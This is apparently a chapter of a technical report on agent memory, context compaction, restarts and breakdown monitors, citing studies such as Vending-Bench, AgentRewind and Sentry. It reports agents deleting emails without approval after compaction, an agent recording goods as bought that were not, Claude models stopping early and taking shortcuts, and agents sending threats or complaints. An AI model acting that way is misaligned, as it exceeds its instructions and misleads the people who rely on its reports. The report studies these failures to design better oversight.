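Keeping notes as separate items prevents a sudden collapse, but the items can still be poor. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this method on AppWorld with the model Qwen3.5-27B. The model completed 65% of tasks with the itemised notes, 66% with no memory, and 73% with the raw logs of earlier tasks in its context. When the method could learn from correct answers, the score with itemised notes rose to 76%. The list seems to work well if the agent has a reliable way to tell which lessons are true.

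Gradual damage is harder to notice than a collapse. The same researchers gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 abstract grid puzzles it had already solved without notes, and had it update its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved all 19. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the decline.

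The fall from 100% exaggerates the harm because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved. In a fairer repeat with 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4's average over ten runs was 58.5% without notes and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let four newer models manage their own notes over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined, so using a better model evidently doesn't eliminate the problem. Compared with their scores without notes, Claude Sonnet 5 finished higher (48% against 40%), GLM 5.2 finished the same, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 10 points lower.

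Rewriting notes damages details such as dates and degrees of certainty. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, followed notes through repeated rewriting. By the fourth round, the timing of an event had changed in 70% of the notes written by one model and 91% of those written by another. The event's status as planned, uncertain or finished had changed in 78% and 93%, respectively. They did not follow an identical set of notes throughout, so these figures describe a trend but do not isolate its cause. In one example, a note that a woman hoped to set up a sports academy was rewritten to describe her as "actively building" it. The FBI run began with a similar mistake, when the agent treated goods expected that day as if they had arrived.

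### Facts, sources and dates

A note is less likely to mislead a later session if it keeps what the agent observed apart from what the agent concluded. For the missing delivery, a good note might look like this:

```
observed:        stocking tool could not find the cola
source:          tool log, 10 May, 08:10
interpretation:  delivery may be late (unconfirmed)
check again:     11 May, 08:00
```

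The first line is true whether the supplier is late, is dishonest or has already arrived, but "The supplier cheated us" is true only if the supplier is dishonest. *MemGuard* (2026), which classifies false memories in chat assistants, gives the stored note "User has anxiety disorder" as an example of an inference that goes well beyond what the user said.

The source lets a later session look up the evidence, and the date shows whether the note may be stale. A different system with the same name, *MemGuard* (2026), also records a confidence level for each memory, when the agent last used it, and whether it is provisional, active, summarised or archived. The scaffold doesn't load provisional memories by default. An unconfirmed suspicion about a supplier could stay provisional until someone checked it.

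Balances, stock and orders should not be in the agent's notes. A note that the shop has $527 is wrong after the next sale, while a database that the payment system updates stays correct. Fortune's vending agent, Vendo, recorded items as bought when they weren't. An order table would have prevented this only if the supplier's confirmation, not the agent, could change an item's status to "bought". If the agent can edit the status, it can make the same error in the database.

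*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) provides the best support for separating facts from interpretation. Its scaffold keeps logs of what the agent did and how each task ended. For a new task, the scaffold retrieves similar logs, and a model may write guidance based on them, which is discarded after one use. The researchers tested this with three open models on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments. Success averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent that had only the logs and 49.0% for one that had only stored lessons.

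A more direct comparison changed only whether the scaffold kept the guidance for later tasks. Discarding it raised Llama 4 Scout's success on household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7%, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's only from 92.7% to 96.0%. Discarding helped in all four combinations of model and benchmark tested, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing, though its size varies a lot. However, the tasks were short and of a few familiar kinds, and an agent running a shop might lose more by discarding a lesson it had learned over months.

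### Checking a note before saving it

A scaffold can also test each note before it enters memory. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) asks a model several times whether a proposed fact is right and stores it only if the average support is high enough. This should catch details that a model invents at random, because it is unlikely to invent the same ones twice. The test would be much weaker against a false belief that an agent holds consistently, such as that its business has closed, because the agent would probably confirm it every time.

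Comparing a note with its source avoids that problem. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) matches each note to the most relevant message in a conversation and checks whether that message implies the note. A model then corrects or discards any part that fails. But the evidence for a true note can be spread over several messages. Liu and Zhao examined 201 notes that were fully supported by their attached sources, and 39 of them needed several passages combined to support them.

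They also measured how well models do this checking. Of 391 notes that models had written about long conversations, 313 had support in the conversation and 78 did not. Three open models then decided which notes to save, with different amounts of evidence and different instructions. They accepted 84% to 97% of the supported notes, but also 59% to 90% of the unsupported ones. Without any check, 20% of the saved notes would have been unsupported. Checking would have reduced that share only to between 14% and 19%, while requiring an extra model call for every note.

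Adding more questions doesn't necessarily improve the check. When Liu and Zhao had the models confirm four additional true details, Gemma's acceptance of valid notes fell from 93% to 3%, while Qwen's hardly changed. Wrongly rejecting a note can also cause failures. On questions that depended on a particular memory, a distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one did at least as much damage.

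A shop has an advantage over a chat assistant here, because code can check many of its facts. Before the agent saves "order 118 never arrived", the scaffold can look up order 118. The model then has to judge only the notes that can't be checked against a record, and the scaffold could mark those as unconfirmed.

### Deleting notes and loading fewer of them

Some notes become outdated, so the scaffold needs a way to remove them. The simplest rule is to delete whatever the agent rarely uses. In Xiong and colleagues' health records experiment, this cut the memory store from 1,881 entries to 379 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The rule suits examples of routine work better than warnings, because a warning that onion futures are illegal might go unused for years and still be worth keeping.

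Xiong and colleagues also deleted entries that had led to poor results. This raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when the scaffold checked results against the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a model judged them, apparently because useful examples were deleted too. Without a reliable judge, it is safer to give notes an expiry date and have the agent reconfirm them.

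Deleting a note may not remove its influence. Wang and colleagues describe how a mistaken rule can shape an agent's actions, which are then logged, and how a model can later infer the same rule from those logs. Their evidence is an association between earlier and later faulty rules, which does not prove that one caused the other. Still, a builder who deletes the note "this supplier cheats" should also look for any angry emails the agent sent because of it.

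Even accurate notes take up context each time the scaffold loads them. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) compared agents with and without a scratchpad. The plain scaffold was an ordinary loop of tool calls. The other added a tool for saving notes and inserted all the notes into the model's instructions on every turn. The 396 tasks covered software, web research and document processing, and each would take a person between a few minutes and more than two hours. Ten open models attempted every task three times with each scaffold, for 23,392 completed runs.

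Khanal and colleagues' detailed results are milder than their abstract's claim that memory "universally" hurt performance on long tasks. They scored each run from 0 to 1 by the weighted share of subtasks the agent completed. On tasks that take a person more than half an hour, the scratchpad lowered the score by 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral Small 3.2. The other eight models lost between nothing and 0.08, and the average loss was about 0.05.

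The study classifies the scratchpad as harmful for six models and neutral for four. That division is not very meaningful, since a loss of 0.03 counts as neutral for DeepSeek V3 but harmful for GLM-4.5 Air. The study also gives no margins of error for the differences. The scratchpad raised Mistral Nemo's score by 0.05 in a 19-task pilot but lowered it by 0.06 in the full study. The overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single result. Nine of the ten models did worse with the scratchpad and none did better, which would be unlikely if the scratchpad made no difference.

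Khanal and colleagues suspect that the overhead is the cause, because saving notes uses steps and the growing notes take up space in the context window. They did not test this. Their scaffold also limited each run to 120,000 input tokens. If that limit applies to all calls combined, loading 1,000 tokens of notes on each of 50 calls would use 50,000 of them. Some agents may therefore have run out of tokens without being confused by their notes. An easy way to test this would be to let the agent open its notes only when it needs them.

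The scratchpad also lasted for only one task, during which the agent could usually still see the events it had written about. An agent starting a new session has no such history and could benefit much more from notes. The study is therefore good evidence against putting every note into every prompt, but it provides little evidence about memory that carries over from one day to the next.

### Notes and the blue blazer

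These experiments all show that careless memory can make an agent worse at its tasks, sometimes worse than with no memory. They don't show whether better notes prevent agitated or grandiose talk or keep an agent in its role, because they measured correct answers and completed tasks. Khanal and colleagues did measure how often an agent's tool use became disorganised, but reported it only for the plain scaffold.

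Few tests of memory hygiene against emotional or identity breakdowns seem to exist. In the best-known case, Claudius recovered from the blue blazer episode after writing a note about an invented meeting with Anthropic security. A scaffold that checked notes against the calendar would have rejected the note, even though it may have helped Claudius recover by giving it a way to explain the episode. The note may also have been irrelevant to the recovery. Either way, later sessions that loaded it would have read about the invented meeting as part of the shop's history.

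It would not be difficult to test directly whether alarming notes make breakdowns more likely. Researchers could start many copies of an agent in the same simulated shop, give half of them notes that record a late refund in plain language and the rest notes that call it a payment apocalypse, and count how many in each group break down. Until someone does this, simple rules are easier to justify than elaborate ones. Dating notes and keeping the balance in a database take almost no effort and help with ordinary errors anyway, whereas having a model check every note requires an extra call each time and, in Liu and Zhao's tests, still let most of the unsupported notes through.

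## Summaries and restarts

Even if an agent keeps good notes, a session's history will eventually outgrow the context window, and the scaffold then has to shorten it. With a sliding window, which *CompAct-Bench* (2026) calls truncation, the scaffold drops the oldest messages as new ones arrive. With compaction, the same agent continues from a summary, which a model usually writes. With a restart, a fresh agent starts from a handoff file, a written record of the current state and the next steps.

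### What happens to a false belief

The Vending-Bench agent that wrote to the FBI believed that its business had closed. It had a sliding window, so the first message stating this belief eventually dropped out. The belief persisted because the agent kept restating it, so the window always held a recent copy. The supplier's confirmation, which could have corrected the belief, was older, and nobody repeated it. A sliding window removes a mistake that the agent makes once, but not one that it keeps repeating.

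Shortening the history also removes facts that the agent needs. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 168 AppWorld tasks, three times each. The agent solved 84.1% of them with its full history, 76.8% with summaries and 53.2% with a sliding window. The sliding window made almost no difference on easy tasks, but on hard ones success fell from 69.8% to 18.5% and the agent took about three times as many steps.

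Compaction keeps more of the old facts, but the summary can state a guess as fact. The model that writes the summary reads the previous summary and everything since, and its new summary replaces both. Suppose it writes "business closed; next step: report the unauthorised fees". The agent can no longer see the failed stocking attempt, and the next summary builds on this one. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect such an error from the compacted context alone.

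Min and Chen examined 667 summaries from OpenClaw, a widely used agent program. Nearly all the names and numbers in them came from a tool's output or the previous summary, but up to 67.7% of the to-do items had no such source. This is partly because of the prompts. Of 29 compaction prompts from popular agent systems, 21 call for decisions or next steps, so the model has to work out what comes next as well as what has happened. In one run, a user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary shortened this to a to-do item about sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend had not asked for.

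Min and Chen traced only failed runs. In 29 of 35, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. A summary lists next steps, so an agent will often carry out its entries in successful runs too, and this count alone doesn't show that following a summary makes failure more likely.

The paper's better evidence comes from a test in which a second model scored each entry for whether it had a source, and a program deleted those that did not. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs rose by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the model and benchmark. This filter should remove "the business is closed", because only the agent said so. But it would have to remove the claim the first time, since the next check counts the previous summary as a source.

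Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-do items in a summary reappeared in the next one, although the model added about four such entries each time. But an unsupported belief that the agent acts on at every step would probably persist.

After a restart, the belief survives only if the handoff file or the agent's lasting notes repeat it. If code generates the handoff file from just the balance, stock and open orders, the file won't include the belief. If the confused agent writes the file, it will probably put "the business is closed" near the top. *Long-running Agents* describes a common restart loop for coding, in which each new session reads a plan, a progress log and a file of rules from disk. The progress log is the most likely of these to contain a false belief.

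In practice, compaction and restarts can be hard to tell apart. According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, most coding tools by default put the summary into a fresh context with the standing instructions and a request to continue. This is close to a restart with the summary as its handoff file. A builder should check what text carries over and who wrote it. Min and Chen's scaffold, for example, kept the agent's latest action word for word, so an agent that had just emailed the FBI would have read that email again after the compaction.

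### "Context anxiety"

Anthropic adopted restarts for a different reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not fix this, but restarts did, and they became essential to the company's scaffold for long coding tasks. Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up early, so Rajasekaran left restarts out of his three-agent scaffold and ran its agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction.

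Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, saw the same behaviour. Its *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to expect the context window to run out, even with plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. A reminder at the start of the prompt was not enough to stop this behaviour, so Cognition added another at the end.

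Cognition also tried enabling the model's million-token window while capping its use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. This suggests that the early finishes were caused by the model's estimate of how many tokens it had left, rather than by the amount of text. Anthropic says it built Sonnet 4.5 to track its available tokens, which is consistent with this explanation.

The reason compaction failed is less clear, since it frees most of the window. Anthropic attributes the failure to compaction not giving the agent a clean slate. The model may also have kept underestimating how much room it had left, or a summary of hours of work may have made the job look nearly done. Neither company gives figures for how often the model finished early. Cognition's trick is simpler than a restart because it needs no handoff file, but Anthropic does not report trying it.

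### Errors that breed errors

An agent may also need a fresh start because its history is full of its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this with an adding task. The model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. On every turn it received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. In the sample dictionary, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so "coach" after "alarm" changes the total from 88 to 57.

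Almost every model got the first turn right. But without step-by-step reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven smaller models in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

Either the length of the history or the errors in it could cause this, so the researchers tested the two separately. They replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, varying the share of errors but not the length of the history, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect, while smaller models had declined. Errors in the history made even the very large models less accurate, and more errors lowered their accuracy further.

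An answer counted as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the history shows 98 after "alarm", the correct answer after "coach" is 67. The decline therefore comes from new mistakes, not old ones carried forward.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. At turn 100, they were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. The researchers suggest that this training steers a model toward the right answer and away from continuing the pattern in its history. The scaffold also deleted reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the model treat each turn independently. Telling Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

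Many current agents run on reasoning models, so one error may lead to more errors less often now than in 2025. However, the researchers tested this effect of reasoning in only one family of models, on a task with a single number to track. o3-mini, a reasoning model, still got stuck in Vending-Bench, typing out its tool calls instead of making them.

The study also tested two remedies for models without this protection. A sliding window let Gemma3 12B continue correctly for longer, and shorter windows worked better. Asking Gemma3 models to recheck their totals helped at first, but the rechecking filled the context window and accuracy then fell sharply.

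The sliding window worked so well because the last total contains everything the model needs for the next turn, but few real jobs are like that. If the last total is wrong, clearing the history doesn't correct it, just as a restart doesn't correct a false statement in the handoff file.

### The case for leaving errors in

Engineers at Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, recommend the opposite. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) advises builders to "leave the wrong turns in the context". He writes that a model becomes less likely to repeat a failed action when it sees the action and the resulting error message. If the scaffold erases the failure, the model has no evidence to adapt to. He calls keeping failures in the context one of the most effective ways to improve an agent, but gives no measurements.

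The two views are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. In the adding task, nothing showed which earlier totals were wrong, so the model had only a pattern to copy. In Ji's example, the error message sits next to the failed action and shows what went wrong.

Ji warns that when Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeats similar actions because its context is full of them. His remedy is to vary the wording and format of the context slightly.

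It makes sense to keep an error in the context while the feedback on it is clear and the agent is still trying different approaches. Clearing it makes sense when there is no correction beside it, or when the agent has read the correction several times and keeps doing the same thing. The agent repeated itself this way in the FBI run, where a longer record of daily fees only led to more complaints.

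A scaffold can also replace ten failed attempts with one line that records the lesson, such as "edit failed: file had changed since last read". Ji's team shortens context reversibly, for example by dropping the text of a web page but keeping its address. However, deleting single messages from the middle of a history can be expensive. Model providers charge less for text they have already processed, and any change means they must process everything after it again. For Claude Sonnet, Ji gives prices of $0.30 per million tokens for stored text and $3 for new text.

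*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025), a follow-up by a different writer to an earlier piece of the same title, reports that by December Manus had changed its scaffold to deal with context rot. A rule about keeping errors may therefore have to be relaxed once the history gets long enough.

### Fresh starts at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, used fresh starts in some of the longest coding runs any company has described. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) explains the design. Planner agents explore the code and create tasks. Worker agents each take one task, finish it and submit their changes, without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh.

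Hundreds of these agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. The browser was far from finished. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes Cursor's chief executive saying it "kind of works". In another run, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one programming framework to another. Lin says the system still needs periodic fresh starts "to combat drift and tunnel vision".

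Lin's account shows that a project can survive many fresh starts, but it doesn't show how much the fresh starts helped. Cursor adopted fresh starts along with separate planners and workers, after an earlier design in which equal agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin doesn't report any run that used the new roles without fresh starts.

Lin also complains that Opus 4.5 tends to stop early and take shortcuts, which sounds like the behaviour Anthropic says the model had largely lost. Both may be right, because Lin was comparing it with GPT-5.2 and Anthropic with Sonnet 4.5. But the fact that Rajasekaran's scaffold worked without restarts doesn't show that they are unnecessary with Opus 4.5 in general.

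Software suits fresh starts because most of the work is in files that a new agent can read. Salle and colleagues found something similar with compaction when they varied how full the context could get before the scaffold summarised it, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every setting. GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with early summaries on a benchmark that involves reproducing research papers, with 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. The study used only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per setting.

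### How often to restart

The right interval between restarts depends on how often agents break down and how disruptive each restart is. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these sources.

Suppose an agent breaks down with probability h at each step and never recovers by itself. The scaffold restarts it every N steps, and each restart costs c steps of work. As long as h × N is small, the chance of a breakdown between two restarts is about h × N. On average the breakdown comes halfway through, so it wastes N/2 steps, or half of the interval. The share of work lost is then about:

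hN/2 + c/N

The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at N = √(2c/h). If an agent breaks down once in 1,000 steps and a restart costs five, the best interval is √(10 × 1,000), or 100 steps:

| Steps between restarts | Lost to breakdowns | Spent on restarts | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.3% | 20% | 21.3% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
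| 100 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |

An interval twice or half as long as the best one adds only 2.5 percentage points of overhead, so a rough estimate of h is enough. This helps because nobody seems to have measured h for agents in real use.

So far this assumes that every restart cures the agent. Now suppose that the handoff file passes the breakdown on with probability q. The next session is then lost from its first step, the one after that is lost with probability q², and so on. These add up to q/(1 − q) extra sessions for each breakdown, and the first term becomes:

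hN(1/2 + q/(1 − q))

If half of all handoffs pass on the breakdown, each breakdown wastes one extra session on average. With restarts every 100 steps, the loss doubles to about 20%. Restarting more often helps only a little, because the new best interval of 58 steps still leaves a loss of about 17%. A better handoff file helps more. If only a tenth of handoffs pass on the breakdown (q = 0.1), the loss at 100 steps is about 11%. Checking the file would be worthwhile even if it doubled the overhead of each restart, since the loss would still be only about 16%.

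The formula also suggests why a better model can make restarts pointless. If an agent breaks down once in 100,000 steps, then without restarts a job of 1,000 steps loses about 0.5% to breakdowns. One restart in the middle would halve that loss but use up another 0.5% itself. The best interval between restarts is shorter than the formula gives if breakdowns become more likely as the history grows, and longer if agents sometimes recover on their own, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did in Vending-Bench.

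### Lost promises, repeated work and missing explanations

After a summary or restart, an agent may also forget what it has promised or been told not to do, which is hard to measure in steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but told it not to act until instructed. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

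The message to continue may have caused some of those deletions. The main comparison can't rule this out because it has no agent that received the message with its history intact. But losing the instruction clearly mattered. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary omitted the instruction, compared with two of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

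In Wang and colleagues' larger tests, mostly with open models and instructions that the researchers had inserted into long histories, summaries kept only 17% of these instructions on average. Summaries did better in the 44 real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, keeping 81% of what users had asked for. They lost only 6% of feature requests, but about 36% of instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. An agent can often infer a requested feature from the code it has already written, but no file shows that the user wanted a folder left untouched.

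Such losses may also build up. On a benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two. Part of the increase may come from the mix of models, since those that compact most often supply more of the later summaries. Omissions also varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7.

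A simple remedy is to have a model extract the user's instructions into a separate list and attach that list to each summary. Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of the instructions this way. A shop could do the same with promises to customers, so that a new agent still has a record of any refund owed.

Repeated work is easier to measure. In Min and Chen's AppWorld runs, the agent took 18.6 steps per task with summaries and 12.1 with its full history. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) attributes repeated work to summaries that compress the newest findings as heavily as everything else, which forces the agent to rediscover them. Keeping the latest messages word for word avoids this, but it also preserves the messages that most need removing when the agent is in a spiral.

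A fresh agent may also not know why the last session failed. If the handoff file lists only the stock and the balance, the new agent could try to stock goods on the morning of their expected delivery and repeat the failure. The scaffold can add a short account from its own log: the stocking tool found no cola at 08:10, the agent then sent 14 complaints, and the program restarted it.

When Salle and colleagues let agents consult the full log of the old session as well as the compacted summary, no model did clearly better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The full log is still worth keeping for the person who has to find out what went wrong.

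## Detecting a breakdown and interrupting it

If an agent breaks down once in 1,000 steps and the scaffold restarts it every 100, about nine in ten restarts interrupt an agent that is working normally. A detector lets the scaffold act only when something seems wrong. This approach needs a signal that a program can measure, a threshold, an intervention, and a check that the intervention worked. In the FBI run, the signal could have been the agent's refusals to continue, with a threshold of three in a row. The program would then have paused the run, called a person, and checked over the next few days whether the agent was selling again.

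### The entropy of tool calls

Khanal and colleagues, who tested the scratchpad on ten open models, also propose a signal called the Meltdown Onset Point. By meltdown they mean a change from coherent work, even if it is incorrect, to incoherent behaviour such as looping over the same tool calls, contradicting earlier observations or inventing tool results. Their program measures how varied the agent's last five tool calls are, using entropy:

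H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is each tool's share of the five calls. Three examples show how H behaves:

| Last five tool calls | Calculation | H |
|---|---|---|
| One tool five times | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| One tool three times, two others once each | −0.6 ln 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Five different tools | −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2 | 1.61 |

The onset point is the first step at which H is above a threshold and has risen by more than a set amount over the previous five steps. The study's threshold is 1.711 bits, or about 1.19 in the natural-log units used here. A window of five calls to three different tools has an H of at most 1.05, so only windows with four or five different tools can exceed the threshold.

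An agent that calls one tool forever therefore has an entropy of zero, so the program never flags it, even though Khanal and colleagues count loops as meltdown. The program would also miss their example of disorganised work, an agent that calls read, write, read, search, read, write, because any five of those calls in a row involve only three tools. But it could flag an agent that works as a competent programmer does, by listing a folder, reading a file, editing it, running the tests and searching the web for the error message.

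The second condition is meant to separate a sudden spike from steady exploration, but the study set the required rise to zero, so any increase satisfies it.

On tasks that take a person at least two hours, the program flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. These two models also did best on those tasks. The program flagged no more than 4% of runs for any of the other eight models, and 0% for Llama 3.1 8B, which completed only about 7% of the work. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to strong models attempting ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral. They describe such a spiral as including repeated calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments, but that would lower the entropy.

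A simpler explanation is that capable agents use more tools, and the program counts some of this as meltdown. Comparing flagged and unflagged runs by the same model on the same tasks would help test this explanation. If both succeeded equally often, the program would be flagging exploration. Khanal and colleagues compare only the models' overall rates and scores, and leave a full check against hand-labelled meltdowns to future work. The 19% is therefore not a usable estimate of how often agents break down.

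Some researchers suggest responding to a flag for a possible breakdown by saving the agent's progress and continuing in a fresh context from the last verified checkpoint. If the flag is wrong, this would do less harm than abandoning the run, but they have not tested the approach.

### Repetition detectors, limits and stop tools

The same study used a separate rule for loops, which ended a run if the agent made the same tool call with the same arguments three times within six steps. The rule catches the exact loops that entropy misses, but not Claude 3.5 Haiku's daily threats to its supplier, because the deadline in them kept changing. It would also stop an agent that checks an empty inbox three times while it waits for a delivery. A tool that lets the agent sleep until the next morning would avoid most such false alarms.

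A detector can look for repeated lack of progress instead. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own monitor with one of this kind, AgentGuard. The version tested there warns the agent when it repeats an action three times in a row without progress, or when too many of its actions are invalid or achieve nothing. In one online shopping task, the warning ended a search loop. In another, the agent had correctly selected product options, but doing so left the page unchanged. The warning led the agent to leave the page, and it then bought the item without those options.

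Limits on turns and spending don't depend on diagnosing a breakdown, so they also work for breakdowns that nobody foresaw. Khanal and colleagues, for example, capped every run at 70 steps. But a limit tight enough to stop a breakdown early will also end some healthy runs. Narrower limits, such as a maximum price per purchase, contain the harm without stopping the agent's other work.

A stop tool, which lets the agent pause the run and call a person, works only if the agent notices that something is wrong. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a case in which asking for help worked. An agent launched a "happy hour" and offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. The agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance only after someone asked whether this was financially viable. It reported $40 in revenue against goods that would cost about $493,345, and eventually cancelled the orders.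 Cash and Claudius, who spent the night celebrating their success, would have had no reason to use a stop tool.

### Going back to before the mistake

After detecting a failure, a program has to decide how much to undo. Clearing the context leaves the agent's changes to files in place, while resetting everything also throws away good work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that can undo part of a run. Before each model decision, the scaffold saves the conversation so far and a snapshot of the workspace files.

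The agent has two extra tools. One lists up to 80 of these checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each. With the other, the agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note on what went wrong and what to try instead. The program then restores the conversation and files to that point and adds the note, along with any from earlier rewinds. For tool calls made before the checkpoint, it copies the results from its log instead of running the tools again, so it doesn't resend an email the agent had already sent.

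In one test, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomy files and build a catalogue, without changing six deliberately damaged test files. It repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode and overwrote all six. When the agent continued, it made new damaged files that didn't match the originals. Restarting from scratch brought the originals back but discarded the repairs, and the agent failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and finished the task.

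The main comparison used 82 engineering tasks, each with between five and twelve requirements. After each submission, an evaluator named the first unmet requirement. A run ended when the agent met them all or failed the same one five times in a row. The researchers ran each method three times, with these average success rates:

| After a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues | 62.2% | 33.7% |
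| The agent restarts from scratch with a record of its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| The agent continues, and a small model blocks actions it judges unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| The agent can rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind did best with both models, although with GPT-5.4 mini its lead over restarts in success rate was not statistically significant. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The agent solved 74 of them with AgentRewind, 70 when it continued and 63 when it restarted.

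Zhuang and colleagues came closer to testing interruption in a smaller experiment on 50 runs that had already ended after five failures on the same requirement. They made two copies of each run and told the agents in both to try a different approach. Most agents stayed stuck, but those that could rewind with AgentRewind recovered in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for those that could only continue.

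GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8% of the time when the program restored both the files and the conversation, but only 43.9% when it restored the conversation alone. That was worse than the 62.2% it achieved by simply continuing, probably because the restored conversation no longer matched the files. A shop agent could have the same problem if it places orders, the scaffold then clears its context, and the handoff file doesn't list those orders.

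AgentRewind can restore only files in the workspace, so it could not undo a payment or an email to the FBI. It also relies on an outside evaluator to show that the agent is stuck, and a shop has no evaluator that reports the first unmet requirement. The agent itself decides whether to rewind. If it were convinced that its business had closed, it might never do so, or it could carry the false belief back in its note.

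### Offering a lesson when the agent needs it

Sentry uses a model to detect breakdowns. At each step, the model reads the task, the proposed action and the agent's last five steps. If the action doesn't fit the required format, the program prompts the agent to correct it. Otherwise, the model checks for a lack of progress, such as a loop or a stalled plan, and for faulty reasoning, such as invented facts or drift from the objective.

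When Sentry finds a failure, it gives the agent a diagnosis and up to five stored lessons from similar cases. One lesson for online shopping is to change a meaningful part of the query if a search keeps returning the same irrelevant page. After ten more steps, a model that doesn't see the task score judges whether the failure has stopped. Sentry stores a new lesson only if it has.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, as the agent, the detector and the judge. They covered 50 tasks on SWE-bench Lite, which consists of software repairs, and 100 on each of the other benchmarks. The results are averages over five runs:

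| Benchmark | No monitor | Best of four other monitors | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (average reward) | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld (checks passed) | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite (issues resolved) | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay (steps completed on websites) | 42.0% | 68.7% | 73.6% |

Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone. It also came first with the larger GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers tested on the two web benchmarks.

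Ji and colleagues report that Sentry resolved 81.7% of the 939 failures it detected, but those failures include badly formatted actions, which are easy to correct. When the failure was a lack of progress, Sentry resolved 64.0% of cases overall and only 34.0% on SWE-bench Lite. Some of these failures would also have ended without help.

To measure that, the researchers copied the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry had offered guidance, then ran one copy with the guidance and one without. Sentry itself classified 33.5% of the agents as recovered without guidance and 60.5% with it. This is good evidence that the guidance helps, though the unguided recoveries also show that many of the failures were brief lapses, not breakdowns. The agent with guidance got the better final score in 74 pairs and the worse score in 25, and the rest tied. Some of those 25 may be due to chance, since a model's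 output varies from run to run.

Interrupting a healthy agent can hurt its performance. When Sentry gave guidance at every scheduled check, whether or not it had found a failure, the WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below that of the agent with no monitor. In a separate test with a fixed set of lessons, keeping the whole set in the agent's context all the time also lowered the reward, from 0.364 to 0.296.

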